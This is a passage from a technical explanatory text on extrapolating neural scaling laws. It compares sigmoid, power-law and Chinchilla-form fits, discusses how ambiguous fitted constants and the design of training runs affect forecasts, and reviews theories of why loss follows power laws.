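Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the sigmoid to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the extrapolated curve closely matched the results from the second half of the run.

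On the same data, a power law with a ceiling did badly. When fitted to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every attempt would be correct, although the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 both times. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late results, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 hours.

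The formulas explain the difference. The sigmoid's remaining gap is (R_max − R₀)·s/(1 + s), where s = (C_mid/C)^B, and the power law replaces s/(1 + s) with s. With the same constants, it therefore overstates the gap by a fraction s. At C_mid the power law doubles the gap, and at three times C_mid it overstates it by 15 percent, using Khatri and colleagues' estimate of B = 1.7 for this run. Fitting the power law to the early part of the run distorts the other constants to compensate.

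The claim about ceilings goes further than the tests. In this run and most of the others, the tests cover a doubling of compute, whereas a ceiling describes performance with unlimited training. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction across three repeated runs, but that measures only repeatability over the range of compute tried. The close agreement is also limited to stable recipes. Some other recipes broke down before reaching large amounts of compute, and a smooth curve fitted to their earlier results would not have predicted this.

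Held-out runs at twice the compute may not show whether performance will level off or keep rising. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both extrapolated reliably to twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning.

Suppose the sigmoid is correct, with B = 1.7, and a line matches its slope at C_mid. When compute doubles from C_mid, the sigmoid reaches 76 percent of the eventual gain and the line reaches 79 percent. When compute increases tenfold from C_mid, the figures are 98 and 148 percent. The two formulas therefore give similar predictions over the range researchers usually test, but very different predictions beyond it.

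### Model size and data together

The Chinchilla form has two variables, so one can hold out larger models, longer training or both. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, used this to test whether the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens really just add up. Their formula has one more constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, the new formula is the Chinchilla form, which adds a function of N to a function of D. In any such formula, a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much data it sees, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. In the new formula, this derivative is k(k − 1) times a positive quantity. It is therefore negative when k is between 0 and 1, which means a larger model helps more when there is more data. Videau and colleagues estimated the derivative directly from neighbouring runs, without assuming either formula.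 It was mostly negative and differed from zero across the whole grid, although it shrank as models and data grew.

They fitted both formulas to 302 runs from Farseer, an existing grid of language models, and to their own smaller grid. The table gives average errors on held-out runs, as percentages of the loss.

| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla form | Farseer, with k | Own grid, Chinchilla form | Own grid, with k |
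|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Inside the range, the Chinchilla form had an R² of 0.995 on Farseer and 0.992 on the new grid, which would satisfy most readers of a scaling-law paper. Its errors were largest at the corners of the grid, where models had too much or too little data for their size. With a local exponent of 0.05, a 5.17 percent error in the loss corresponds to an error of about a factor of 2.7 in compute.

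The bottom row deserves some caution because it rests on seven runs for Farseer and three for the other grid, and the improvement on Farseer is no larger than the variation between repeated fits. The extra constant also helps less on other data. For Hoffmann's original measurements and a set of models trained on code, both formulas predicted about equally well, and k was between about 0.77 and 0.90, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 on the two main grids.

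The better formula doesn't establish the floor, E, either, because formulas with very different floors can make good predictions at the next scale. On Farseer, adding k changed the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03, since a slowly falling term and a constant can look alike over the measured range. Videau and colleagues don't interpret 0.03 as evidence that the loss could fall almost to zero.

Adding the constant k also changes the recommended number of tokens per parameter. At ten times the compute covered by the Farseer data, the two formulas' recommendations differ by about a factor of ten. With k included, the recommended ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on the other grid, so neither trend holds generally.

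A simpler formula can still be better for a narrower task. Videau and colleagues also grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group. Near the best ratio, fitting a separate power law with a floor to each group gave an average error of 0.77 percent. The formula with k, fitted to all the groups together, had an error of 0.88 percent, and the Chinchilla form had 3.47 percent. A laboratory that has fixed its ratio may need only the one-variable law, though it can't use that law to check whether the ratio is a good one.

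### The GPT-4 prediction

Most of these tests use runs that had already finished, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made shortly after training began. The company fitted a power law with a floor, L = E + A·C^−α, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, without any partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the fitted curve.

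Extrapolating this far is a much harder test than extrapolating over a doubling, because a bend too slight to notice in the small runs could have grown over four orders of magnitude. In the earlier example of compute-optimal training, a power law without a floor missed by 0.47 nats after a 10,000-fold increase.

The success also depended on how OpenAI trained its models and what it chose to predict. OpenAI had built its training methods to behave predictably across scales because it could not tune the full-sized model extensively. It chose to predict loss partly because loss is less noisy than other measures.

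OpenAI's published evidence for its GPT-4 forecast is a plot with one large model on it. The company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and it did not compare the forecast with forecasts from other formulas. Companies are also more likely to publish forecasts that came true. Still, the prediction is a counterexample to the view that scaling laws only describe the runs used to fit them, because a power law with a floor held far beyond its fitted range when the training recipe stayed the same.

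### What extra flexibility can't do

The most flexible formula can fit bends that simple ones miss, but it can be less accurate on other curves. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on 192 training curves from language models, the broken power law had the largest average error of the five formulas, 0.100, against 0.073 for the pure power law and 0.041 for M4. On 16 curves with double descent, it had the smallest error, 0.047, against 0.091 for M4. Its extra constants helped on curves with the shapes they can describe, but mostly made the fit less reliable on others.

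Noise makes this worse when there are few runs. A broken power law with one break has six constants, and Caballero and colleagues fitted it to the scores of seven GPT-3 models of different sizes. They then predicted the score of an eighth model, more than ten times larger than any in the fit. The predictions were accurate for some tests, but they say that scores on many others vary too much between seeds and would need considerably more than seven sizes. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest holding out the largest few of the runs available for fitting. That way, the runs reserved for the final comparison aren't also used to choose the formula.

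Clauset, Shalizi and Newman describe a similar problem with probability distributions in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. They drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot, and at that sample size their test usually could not reject a power law for any of them. They therefore recommend checking whether the data lie further from the fitted power law than simulated power-law data would, then comparing the power law's likelihood with those of specific alternatives. They applied this method to 24 data sets that people had thought followed power laws. It ruled out a power law for some and did not rule it out for others. They also warn that a family of curves with enough constants will almost always fit better, so researchers need to use their knowledge of the subject to choose the alternatives.

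More data of the same kind would not remove every limit on extrapolation. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using 144 to 1,008 training examples and averaging over more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The error fell slowly up to about 415 examples and much faster after that. The broken power law predicted the error for the largest training sets well, but only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

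To test whether noise was the cause, they generated noise-free data from the fitted formula and tried again. They still needed points up to at least 415 examples, roughly where the break occurs. They conclude that a sufficiently sharp break limits how early anyone can predict the rest of the curve, even with infinitely many seeds. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, they know of no way to extrapolate past it.

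The formula for the local exponent shows why. At scale x, a break at scale d contributes the fraction s/(1 + s) of its full change, where s = (x/d)^(1/f). For a gradual break with f = 1, a third of the change has already happened at half the break's scale, so a careful measurement of the slope could detect it. For a sharp break with f = 0.1, only a thousandth has happened by then, and runs that stop there would look almost the same if the break were ten times further away or did not exist.

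One response is to forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. The prior-data fitted network of Lee and colleagues is a transformer trained on 1.6 million synthetic examples of scaling curves. They built the curves by joining pieces of M3, M4 and a rising function at random points, then adding noise. The network learned to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. For a real curve, it returns a probability distribution for each later point, which can be wider where the measurements allow several continuations.

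Its central predictions were also more accurate on average than those of the five formulas, with errors of 0.028 on the image tasks, 0.027 on the 192 language-model curves and 0.034 on the double-descent curves. M4 did slightly better on a few simple language-modelling curves, perhaps because the network had to allow for complications that those curves didn't have.

But the probabilities depend on the synthetic curves. When a synthetic curve never rose, Lee and colleagues always started the forecast after its last break, so the network was never trained to predict a further break in such a curve. They thought these breaks were too hard to predict and that including them would make the forecasts too uncertain. In one double-descent example, the network was given only the first falling stretch and missed the rise that followed. A narrow range from this network therefore describes how a falling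 curve would continue without another break, and doesn't account for the chance of one.

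## Finding how far apart the predictions of equally good fits can be

A forecast can be wrong even when the true curve has no hidden break and follows the chosen formula exactly, because the runs may not contain enough information to determine the formula's constants. Many sets of constants then fit the runs about equally well but give different predictions at larger scale, and a fitting program normally returns just one of them.

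### Trading the floor against the exponent

In the formula L = E + A·C^−α, raising the floor E leaves less of the loss for the power-law term, so that term has to fall faster. A higher floor with a larger exponent α can therefore match the same runs as a lower floor with a smaller one. The table uses the earlier example of compute-optimal training, with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.178. The two rival curves were matched to it only at the first four points.

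| Compute, relative to the starting point | True curve | Floor 1.6, exponent 0.135 | Floor 1.9, exponent 0.214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.96 |

At those four points, both alternative curves stay within about 0.02 nats of the true curve, which is Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of the variation between random seeds. But the low-floor curve predicts that reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about 9,500 times the starting compute, while the high-floor curve predicts about 82,000 times. Only the low-floor curve ever reaches a loss of 1.85.

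The trade-off works because of the same local approximation that makes curves look straight. Suppose the floor rises by δ. To keep the predictions unchanged, the power-law term must fall by δ at every scale in the fitted range. Small changes in A and α change that term by C^−α·(a + b·ln C), where a and b can take any values. To cancel the higher floor exactly, a + b·ln C would have to equal −δ·C^α. This is impossible because C^α is exponential in ln C, but an exponential is nearly a straight line over a short range, so the changes can nearly cancel the higher floor.

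If the range extends w to either side of its centre in ln C, the remaining mismatch is roughly δ·(αw)²/4. For an exponent of 0.178 and a thousandfold range, that is about a tenth of δ, so moving the floor by 0.1 nats changes the predictions by about 0.01 nats, and somewhat more at the small end of the range. Doubling the number of orders of magnitude would make the mismatch about four times as large. The floor is harder to determine when the exponent is small, as it is for language models.

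The trade-off also appears in real data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla form to 217 of Hoffmann's runs, all with less than 10^21 operations. Minimizing squared errors gave a floor of 1.905, with exponents of 0.351 for parameters and 0.459 for data. Minimizing a score that puts less weight on outliers gave a floor of 1.827, with exponents of 0.324 and 0.408. The refit used in earlier examples, from Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, has a floor of 1.817.

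At 20 tokens per parameter, the predictions of Czech's two fits differ by less than 0.004 nats for models with 300 million, 1 billion or 2 billion parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, they predict losses of 1.948 and 1.887. The fit with the lower floor predicts a loss of 1.948 for a model with about 140 billion parameters, which would take about a fiftieth of the compute to train.

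Because the curve is so flat near the floor, this fiftyfold difference in predicted compute corresponds to a difference of only 3 percent in predicted loss. Either fit may be good enough for predicting the loss of a planned model, but neither is good enough for predicting when models will reach a given loss.

### What the standard fitting routine leaves open

Researchers often fit the Chinchilla form with a routine from Hoffmann and colleagues. For each run, the routine takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss. It squares differences up to 0.001 and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, so a single bad run can't dominate. The average over all runs is the fitting error. To minimize it, the routine starts from each of 4,500 combinations of values for the five constants, adjusts them until the error stops falling, and keeps the fit with the lowest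 error.

The fitting error has many local minima, and the routine's output doesn't show whether a lower one lies between its starting points. Mlodozeniec and Frei found in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) that adding starting points doesn't always help. On runs from Meta's Llama 3 project, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than a grid of 3,125.

A fit's starting point can also bias it towards the expected answer. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (*(Mis)Fitting*, 2025) refitted Hoffmann's data from several starting points. When they started from Hoffmann's published constants, they got nearly the same law, although starting from the full grid of points gave a fit with a lower error.

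Even a perfect search returns only one fit, without showing how many others are almost as good. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the runs is a common way to estimate uncertainty, but it doesn't help if the optimizer stops too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei recount that this happened in Hoffmann's own analysis and produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

### Ruling out whole regions of constants

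Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a method that rules out many combinations of constants at once. For a formula with one variable, they rewrite the power law with a floor as

L = E + P·r^s

where s is ln(C/C_min), C_min is the compute of the smallest run, P is the size of the power-law term at that run, and r is e^−α. In this form, raising E, P or r never lowers the predicted loss of any run.

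A box is defined by a lowest and a highest value for each of the three constants. Setting all three to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest. If the predictions for one run range from 2.6 to 2.9 but the measured loss was 2.5, every fit in the box is at least 0.1 nats too high for that run. Computing the fitting error from the smallest possible miss on each run gives a lower bound on the error of every fit in the box.

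The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with one box big enough to hold every plausible fit.
2. Take the box with the lowest bound, cut it in half along its longest side, and calculate a bound for each half.
3. Test the corners of the new boxes as fits, and keep the best fit found so far.
4. Discard any box whose bound is no better than that fit.
5. Repeat until the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

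Unlike Hoffmann's routine, the search guarantees that when it stops, no fit in the original box can beat the best one found by more than the tolerance.

A similar search finds the prediction envelope, the range of predictions from all fits whose error is close enough to the minimum. To find the top of the envelope at some larger scale, the search always examines the box with the highest possible prediction there and discards boxes in which every fit is too poor. It stops when every fit in the box with the highest possible prediction is good enough, to within a small margin. The same method, applied to the lowest possible prediction, finds the bottom, and repeating both searches at many scales gives the whole envelope.

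The worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of constants. With three constants, computing each edge of the envelope took at most 45 seconds per scale. With five, Mlodozeniec and Frei could find certified best fits, but computing certified envelopes at tight tolerances exceeded their compute budget.

### A 75-fold gap in synthetic data

To show how wide an envelope can be, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten measurements between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2 percent noise, and fitted a power law with a floor. They found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12 percent and were both certified to be within 1 percent of the minimum error. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The full envelope of predicted losses there ran from 0.12 to 0.24.

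Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to be ambiguous, so this shows what can happen rather than what usually does. The underlying curve also joined two power laws without a floor, with an exponent of 0.47 at small scale and 0.33 at large scale, rather than following a single power law with a floor.

Extending that curve to the target scale gives a loss of about 0.045, far below the bottom of the envelope. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only fits of the chosen formula, so a prediction envelope doesn't replace a comparison with alternative formulas. Checking the residuals would also have shown that the formula did not really fit, because the smallest possible fitting error corresponds to an average miss of about 6 percent, three times the noise level.

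In another test, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated data from the fitted formula, with a floor of 0.5, an exponent of 0.21 and 0.1 percent noise. They then mapped all the fits within a tolerance equivalent to an average miss of about 2 percent. These fits formed a long, curved region in the space of constants, and their predictions diverged at larger scale. The ambiguity can therefore arise even with the right formula, although this tolerance was far looser than the noise required.

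### Four published sets of runs

Mlodozeniec and Frei next analyzed four sets of runs from real language models, with 81 to 149 runs in each set. Two sets were digitized from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers, one came from Apple, and one came from Delphi, an open project to study scaling.

For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla form with the standard routine, using 3,125 starting points. They then searched other fits with equal or lower fitting error for the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, these fits disagreed about the compute needed for a target loss by a factor of 14 in one set and up to 146 in another. The search was local and may have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

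Part of the spread in these ranges comes from poor optimization. The certified bounds show that the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the smallest possible fitting error. When a standard fit's error is far above that minimum, many other fits can match it, including some that a better optimizer would reject. Starting the optimizer from denser grids of points generally lowered the error and narrowed the range. The rest of the spread comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain even with a perfect optimizer.

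How much excess error is acceptable depends on the noise. For least squares with independent normal noise, the usual approximate 95 percent confidence region contains every fit whose sum of squared errors is at most

1 + p·F/(n − p)

times the minimum, where p is the number of constants, n is the number of runs and F is a value from a statistical table. With ten runs and three constants, this is 2.9 times the minimum. With five constants and 81 to 149 runs, it is 1.15 to 1.08 times the minimum.

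The standard routine doesn't use squared errors, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that a tolerance of 1 percent was, if anything, too strict for ten noisy measurements. They also suggest that a fit 2 percent above the minimum is about as credible as the best fit, while one 180 percent above it is a bad fit. We can't say how much of the 14-fold to 146-fold range would remain after better optimization, because we don't have certified envelopes for the four real sets.

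Some scores can be optimized with a better method. Czech and colleagues point out that once the two exponents of the Chinchilla form are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the floor and the other two constants directly, so the search covers two dimensions instead of five. On noise-free synthetic data, this method recovered all the constants almost exactly. It applies to squared errors in the loss, not directly to the standard routine's score. It also finds only the best fit, so users still need to look for others that are nearly as good.

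A forecast can succeed even when the envelope is wide. Delphi's developers held out seven larger runs, up to about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and reported that their scaling law extrapolated that far. This is evidence for their law, but the larger runs were needed to rule out fits that matched the smaller runs and made quite different predictions.

### Why the ratio of data to parameters should vary

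More informative runs can resolve the remaining ambiguity. A wider range of compute helps, but how the runs divide that compute between parameters and data matters too. Many studies train every model at the same ratio, often 20 tokens per parameter.

With D = kN, the Chinchilla form becomes

L = E + A·N^−α + B·k^−β·N^−β

If the two exponents are equal, this simplifies to L = E + (A + B·k^−α)·N^−α. The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, and any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well.

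For example, let both exponents be 0.31 and train every model at 20 tokens per parameter. Setting A to 250 and B to 380 gives practically the same losses as 200 and 506, or 150 and 633. The best ratio of tokens to parameters in this case is (B/A)^(1/α), which is about 4 for the first pair, 20 for the second and 104 for the third. Runs at a single ratio therefore can't show whether that ratio is good, however many runs there are and however little noise they have.

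In practice the exponents differ a little, which in principle separates the two terms. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) used the condition number to calculate how much this helps. It compares how strongly the runs constrain the best- and worst-determined combinations of A and B. When all runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number grows as 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other. With Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, 1/(α − β)² is about 278.

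They also derived a test that a researcher can apply before training, using the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed, including three that used only one ratio. Hoffmann's runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four. A miss of that size leaves the split between A and B poorly determined but doesn't make the whole fit useless.

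Kricheli and colleagues then trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One design used 12 ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, which varied the ratio much more. They fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design and compared the predictions on the same held-out runs.

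The narrow design fitted its own runs better, with an average R² of 0.985 against 0.953 for the wider design. On held-out runs, the wider design did better, with an average error of 0.156 nats against 0.237, and it won 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. Those comparisons reused the same trained models with 30 different seeds for the fitting program, so they were not independent experiments. The wider design won less often, 72 percent of the time, on held-out runs that continued the narrow design's own pattern of ratios, where the narrow design should do best.

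On text from Wikipedia, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, and the wider one C^0.68. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the model would grow 12-fold under the first law and 110-fold under the second. The wider design's fit had a floor of zero, the lowest value allowed, so its exponent isn't very reliable either.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Kricheli and colleagues compared subsets of equal size from ten public collections of runs, and even the narrower subsets contained several ratios. Fits to the more spread-out subsets were more accurate in only half of the comparisons. The algebra shows that runs at a single ratio can't separate the two terms, but it is less clear how much accuracy researchers gain by widening an already varied design.

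As a practical design, they suggest dividing the runs evenly between two well-separated ratios of tokens to parameters. For example, twenty runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter pass their test. But two ratios are enough only if the Chinchilla form is right. Checking the form requires runs at ratios in between and at the corners of the grid, where Videau and colleagues found the form's largest errors.

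### Fitting parabolas to equal-compute curves

Another popular method from Hoffmann and colleagues avoids fitting all five constants. For each of several compute budgets, researchers train models of different sizes and plot the loss against ln N. The small models have too few parameters and the large ones see too little data, so the points form a valley. Researchers fit a parabola to each valley, take its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fit a straight line to these sizes against compute on a log-log plot.

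The parabola is itself a local approximation. Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the best size for the budget. Near w = 0, the Chinchilla form with fixed compute gives

L ≈ L* + ½κw²·(1 + (β − α)·w/3 + …)

where L* is the lowest loss and κ is the curvature there. If α and β are equal, the valley is symmetric and the parabola has its lowest point in the right place. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the fitted parabola shifts. When model sizes extend W to either side of N* in ln N, the error in ln N* is roughly (α − β)·W²/10.

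Czech and colleagues measured this error with noise-free data from Hoffmann's formula. The intercept of the final line was off by 0.3 percent when the sizes ran from half to twice the best one, and by 4.1 percent when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one. With the wider range, the recommended number of tokens was 5.1 percent too low. The slope was exactly right in both cases, because the parabola shifts by the same factor at every budget.

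Badly centred model sizes can do more harm. If researchers guess the best size well at small budgets but less accurately as budgets grow, the shift changes with compute and the slope is wrong. Narrowing the grid makes this error worse, though it reduces the error from the asymmetry.

Czech and colleagues digitized the Llama 3 runs and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used for the largest Llama 3 model. The parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60 percent higher than a direct fit of the Chinchilla form did. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5 percent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $0.4 to $2.9 million.

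This waste is modest for an extrapolation over a factor of several thousand. The valley is flat near its lowest point, so a sizeable error in the number of tokens wastes little compute. With a local exponent of 0.05, wasting 6.5 percent of the compute raises the loss by about 0.3 percent. Most of the waste does not come from the valley's asymmetry. In a simulation with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents, a narrow grid and increasingly off-centre sizes, the waste was only 0.2 percent. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre runs and budgets with little visible curvature from the real data, the two methods nearly agreed.

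The 6.5 percent figure is uncertain because the direct fit used as the benchmark comes from one of the four sets of runs with wide prediction envelopes. Still, the comparison shows that a scaling law can be useful for deciding how to split a budget even when it can't predict the resulting loss precisely.

### What a scaling claim should disclose

Readers can look for other good fits only if they have the measurements, and they often don't. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a quantitative law. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Most papers reported no meaningful check of the law they proposed.

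Li and colleagues also tested how much such details matter by refitting three sets of runs in different ways. The choice of runs could predetermine the optimal number of tokens per parameter that the fit predicted. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the predicted optimum at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The choice of score had a smaller effect, but the predicted optimum still varied widely.

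They propose a detailed checklist for future papers. A shorter list, which adds the range of predictions, would ask for:

- the formula, and how the researchers counted parameters, tokens and compute
- a table of every run, with its size, data and result, including the runs left out of the fit and the reasons for leaving them out
- how they chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings at each size, and how much results varied between seeds
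- the score, optimizer and starting points used for fitting, preferably with the code
- predictions for held-out runs, and how far beyond the fitted range those runs were
- the range of predictions at the target scale from all fits that match the runs within the noise, with the tolerance stated

If a paper can provide only one of these, it should be the table of runs, because readers can use it to calculate the slopes, try other formulas and search for rival fits themselves.

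## Asking why the slope should stay the same at larger scale

The measured runs are often consistent with a wide range of predictions for larger models. A theory of why loss follows a power law could narrow that range by tying the exponent to something researchers can measure without training those models. Researchers could also use it to predict where the power law should stop holding. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory in 2020 and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust their laws, though they could still show that the laws had to fail at some scale.

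### Two laws that cross

As mentioned earlier, Kaplan's laws for data and compute eventually contradict each other. The recommended way of spending compute uses about 2 × 10^10·C^0.27 tokens, with C in petaflop/s-days. Putting this amount into the law for data gives the lowest loss that so much text allows, which we can compare with the law for compute:

Data law: L ≈ 2.12·C^−0.026

Compute law: L ≈ 2.66·C^−0.050

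With these constants, the two lines meet at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, close to Kaplan's round figure of 10^4 (8.6 × 10^23 operations). Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

The lines are nearly parallel, so the crossing point is very uncertain. Shifting either line by one percent moves the crossing by a factor of 1.5. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the formula for the amount of text as 4 × 10^10·C^0.26, a small change that puts the crossing near 110,000 petaflop/s-days.

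Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, so that the loss there, about 1.7 nats, would roughly equal the floor. Hoffmann's fitted floor of 1.69 is weak support for this, because it came from different text split into different tokens, and Epoch AI's refit of the same runs raised it to 1.82.

Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 44 times the compute at the crossing. By then, developers were training on far more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. With Llama's compute, Kaplan's allocation would use about 0.7 trillion tokens, for which the data law gives a minimum loss of 1.52, above the 1.39 that the compute law predicts. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute is enough for about 11 trillion tokens, which lowers the minimum to 1.16 and removes the contradiction.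 Under this allocation, data grows as C^0.5 and the data law falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the compute law, so the lines don't meet at any realistic scale.

Kaplan's own results contained a hint of this. The data had to grow as about C^0.54 to keep overfitting under control. That exponent is twice the one in the recommended allocation and close to Hoffmann's later figure.

Removing the contradiction doesn't make either law right, since neither includes a floor on the loss. But checking for contradictions takes almost no effort and works for any set of scaling laws that share a variable. The Chinchilla form passes this check automatically because it adds the penalties for limited parameters and limited data in one formula.

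### Many components of shrinking importance

Most theories of scaling start from a power law in the data. Suppose that a task has many independent components, and that failing to capture the k-th largest adds k^−b to the loss. A model that captures the K largest components is left with the sum of the rest, which an integral approximates:

∑ k^−b over all k > K ≈ K^(1−b)/(b − 1)

This is the same result as for the skills in the quantization model, with an exponent of b − 1. If b is 1.3, capturing ten times as many components halves the remaining loss.

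Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, work out a version for models that are linear in their parameters. In these models, the components are independent directions in which the input features vary, and the spectrum lists the amount of variation along each direction, from largest to smallest. If the kth value in the spectrum falls as k^−(1+α), the loss falls as a power law with exponent α, whether researchers add parameters or data. Images of handwritten digits have a spectrum close to this form.

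The question is then how far the power law in the data extends. Suppose the list of components stops at the M-th. The remainder becomes

(K^(1−b) − M^(1−b))/(b − 1)

This differs from the first formula only by a constant, so the loss is still a power law plus a constant up to the cut-off, but a fit will give a floor that is too low. For example, suppose the true floor is 1.8, the list stops at M = 1,000,000 components, and the loss above the floor is 10·(K^−0.3 − M^−0.3).

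| Components captured | True loss | Power law with floor, fitted below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 100,000 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1 million | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10 million | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| 100 million | 1.80 | 1.68 |

The fitted floor is 1.64, and the fit is perfect until progress stops. No check on runs below the cut-off could reveal the problem, because the formula predicts all of them exactly, including held-out runs. Only someone who already knew the true floor would see that the loss above it falls faster and faster.

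A plateau of this kind appears in Maloney, Roberts and Sully's *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). They generate artificial data from a fixed number of hidden features with a power-law spectrum, pass the data through random nonlinear functions, and fit a linear model to the results. The nonlinear functions extend the spectrum's power law as the model grows. The loss then behaves like Kaplan's laws as long as the number of hidden features is much larger than the sizes of both the training set and the model. When either size exceeds the number of hidden features, the model enters a different regime, which they said nobody had yet seen in language models.

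This plateau differs from an ordinary bottleneck, where a model stops improving because it has too little data, or too few parameters to use more data. Increasing the scarce resource removes a bottleneck, but it can't add features that the data don't contain. Maloney and colleagues could set the number of hidden features in their artificial data, but they did not know it for images or text, so their theory gives a reason for the line to end but doesn't predict where.

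The sum also requires b to be greater than 1. Otherwise the total for an infinite list is infinite, and the total for a finite list depends on where it ends, however long it is. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a case near this boundary in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. Their model predicts each token from the previous one alone and represents each token by a list of m random numbers. It has a power law in m only if token frequencies fall with rank faster than 1/rank. In the two collections of English text they measured, the frequency exponents were 0.935 and 0.944, just below the threshold of 1.

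If the exponent is exactly 1 and data are plentiful, the model's error above the best achievable is proportional to ln(V/m) when the width m is much smaller than the vocabulary size V. The local exponent of this excess error is 1/ln(V/m), which changes with width. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it is 0.145 at a width of 50 and 0.217 at a width of 500, and either value could be mistaken for a constant scaling exponent. The excess error reaches zero when the width equals the number of distinct tokens in the training text. Experiments on real text matched the predicted curves closely, but the model sees only one previous token and is much simpler than a modern language model.

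### Dividing the data into smaller regions

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent from the geometry of the data. A photograph contains millions of numbers, but photographs of one object under different lighting and from different angles vary in only a few ways, so they lie near a surface with few dimensions, called the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network divides this surface into regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

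If the surface has d dimensions and each region has side s, the number of regions is N = s^−d. A constant approximation in each region has an error proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², or N^(−2/d). A linear approximation has an error proportional to s², so its squared error is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d). Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and their parameters limit how many pieces they can adjust independently. This gives

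α ≈ 4/d

The same exponent applies to the cross-entropy loss of a language model, measured above its floor.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring data points in a trained network's final layer, and the exponents followed 4/d closely. The agreement was poor for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would require about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90, which implies an exponent of at most 0.044. They treat 4/d as a lower limit in general, because a network can exploit simple structure in the data to learn faster. The language result is consistent with that limit but doesn't confirm the formula. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 describes the loss above the floor, as the theory does, but using it makes the mismatch larger, because it would require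 only about 12 dimensions.

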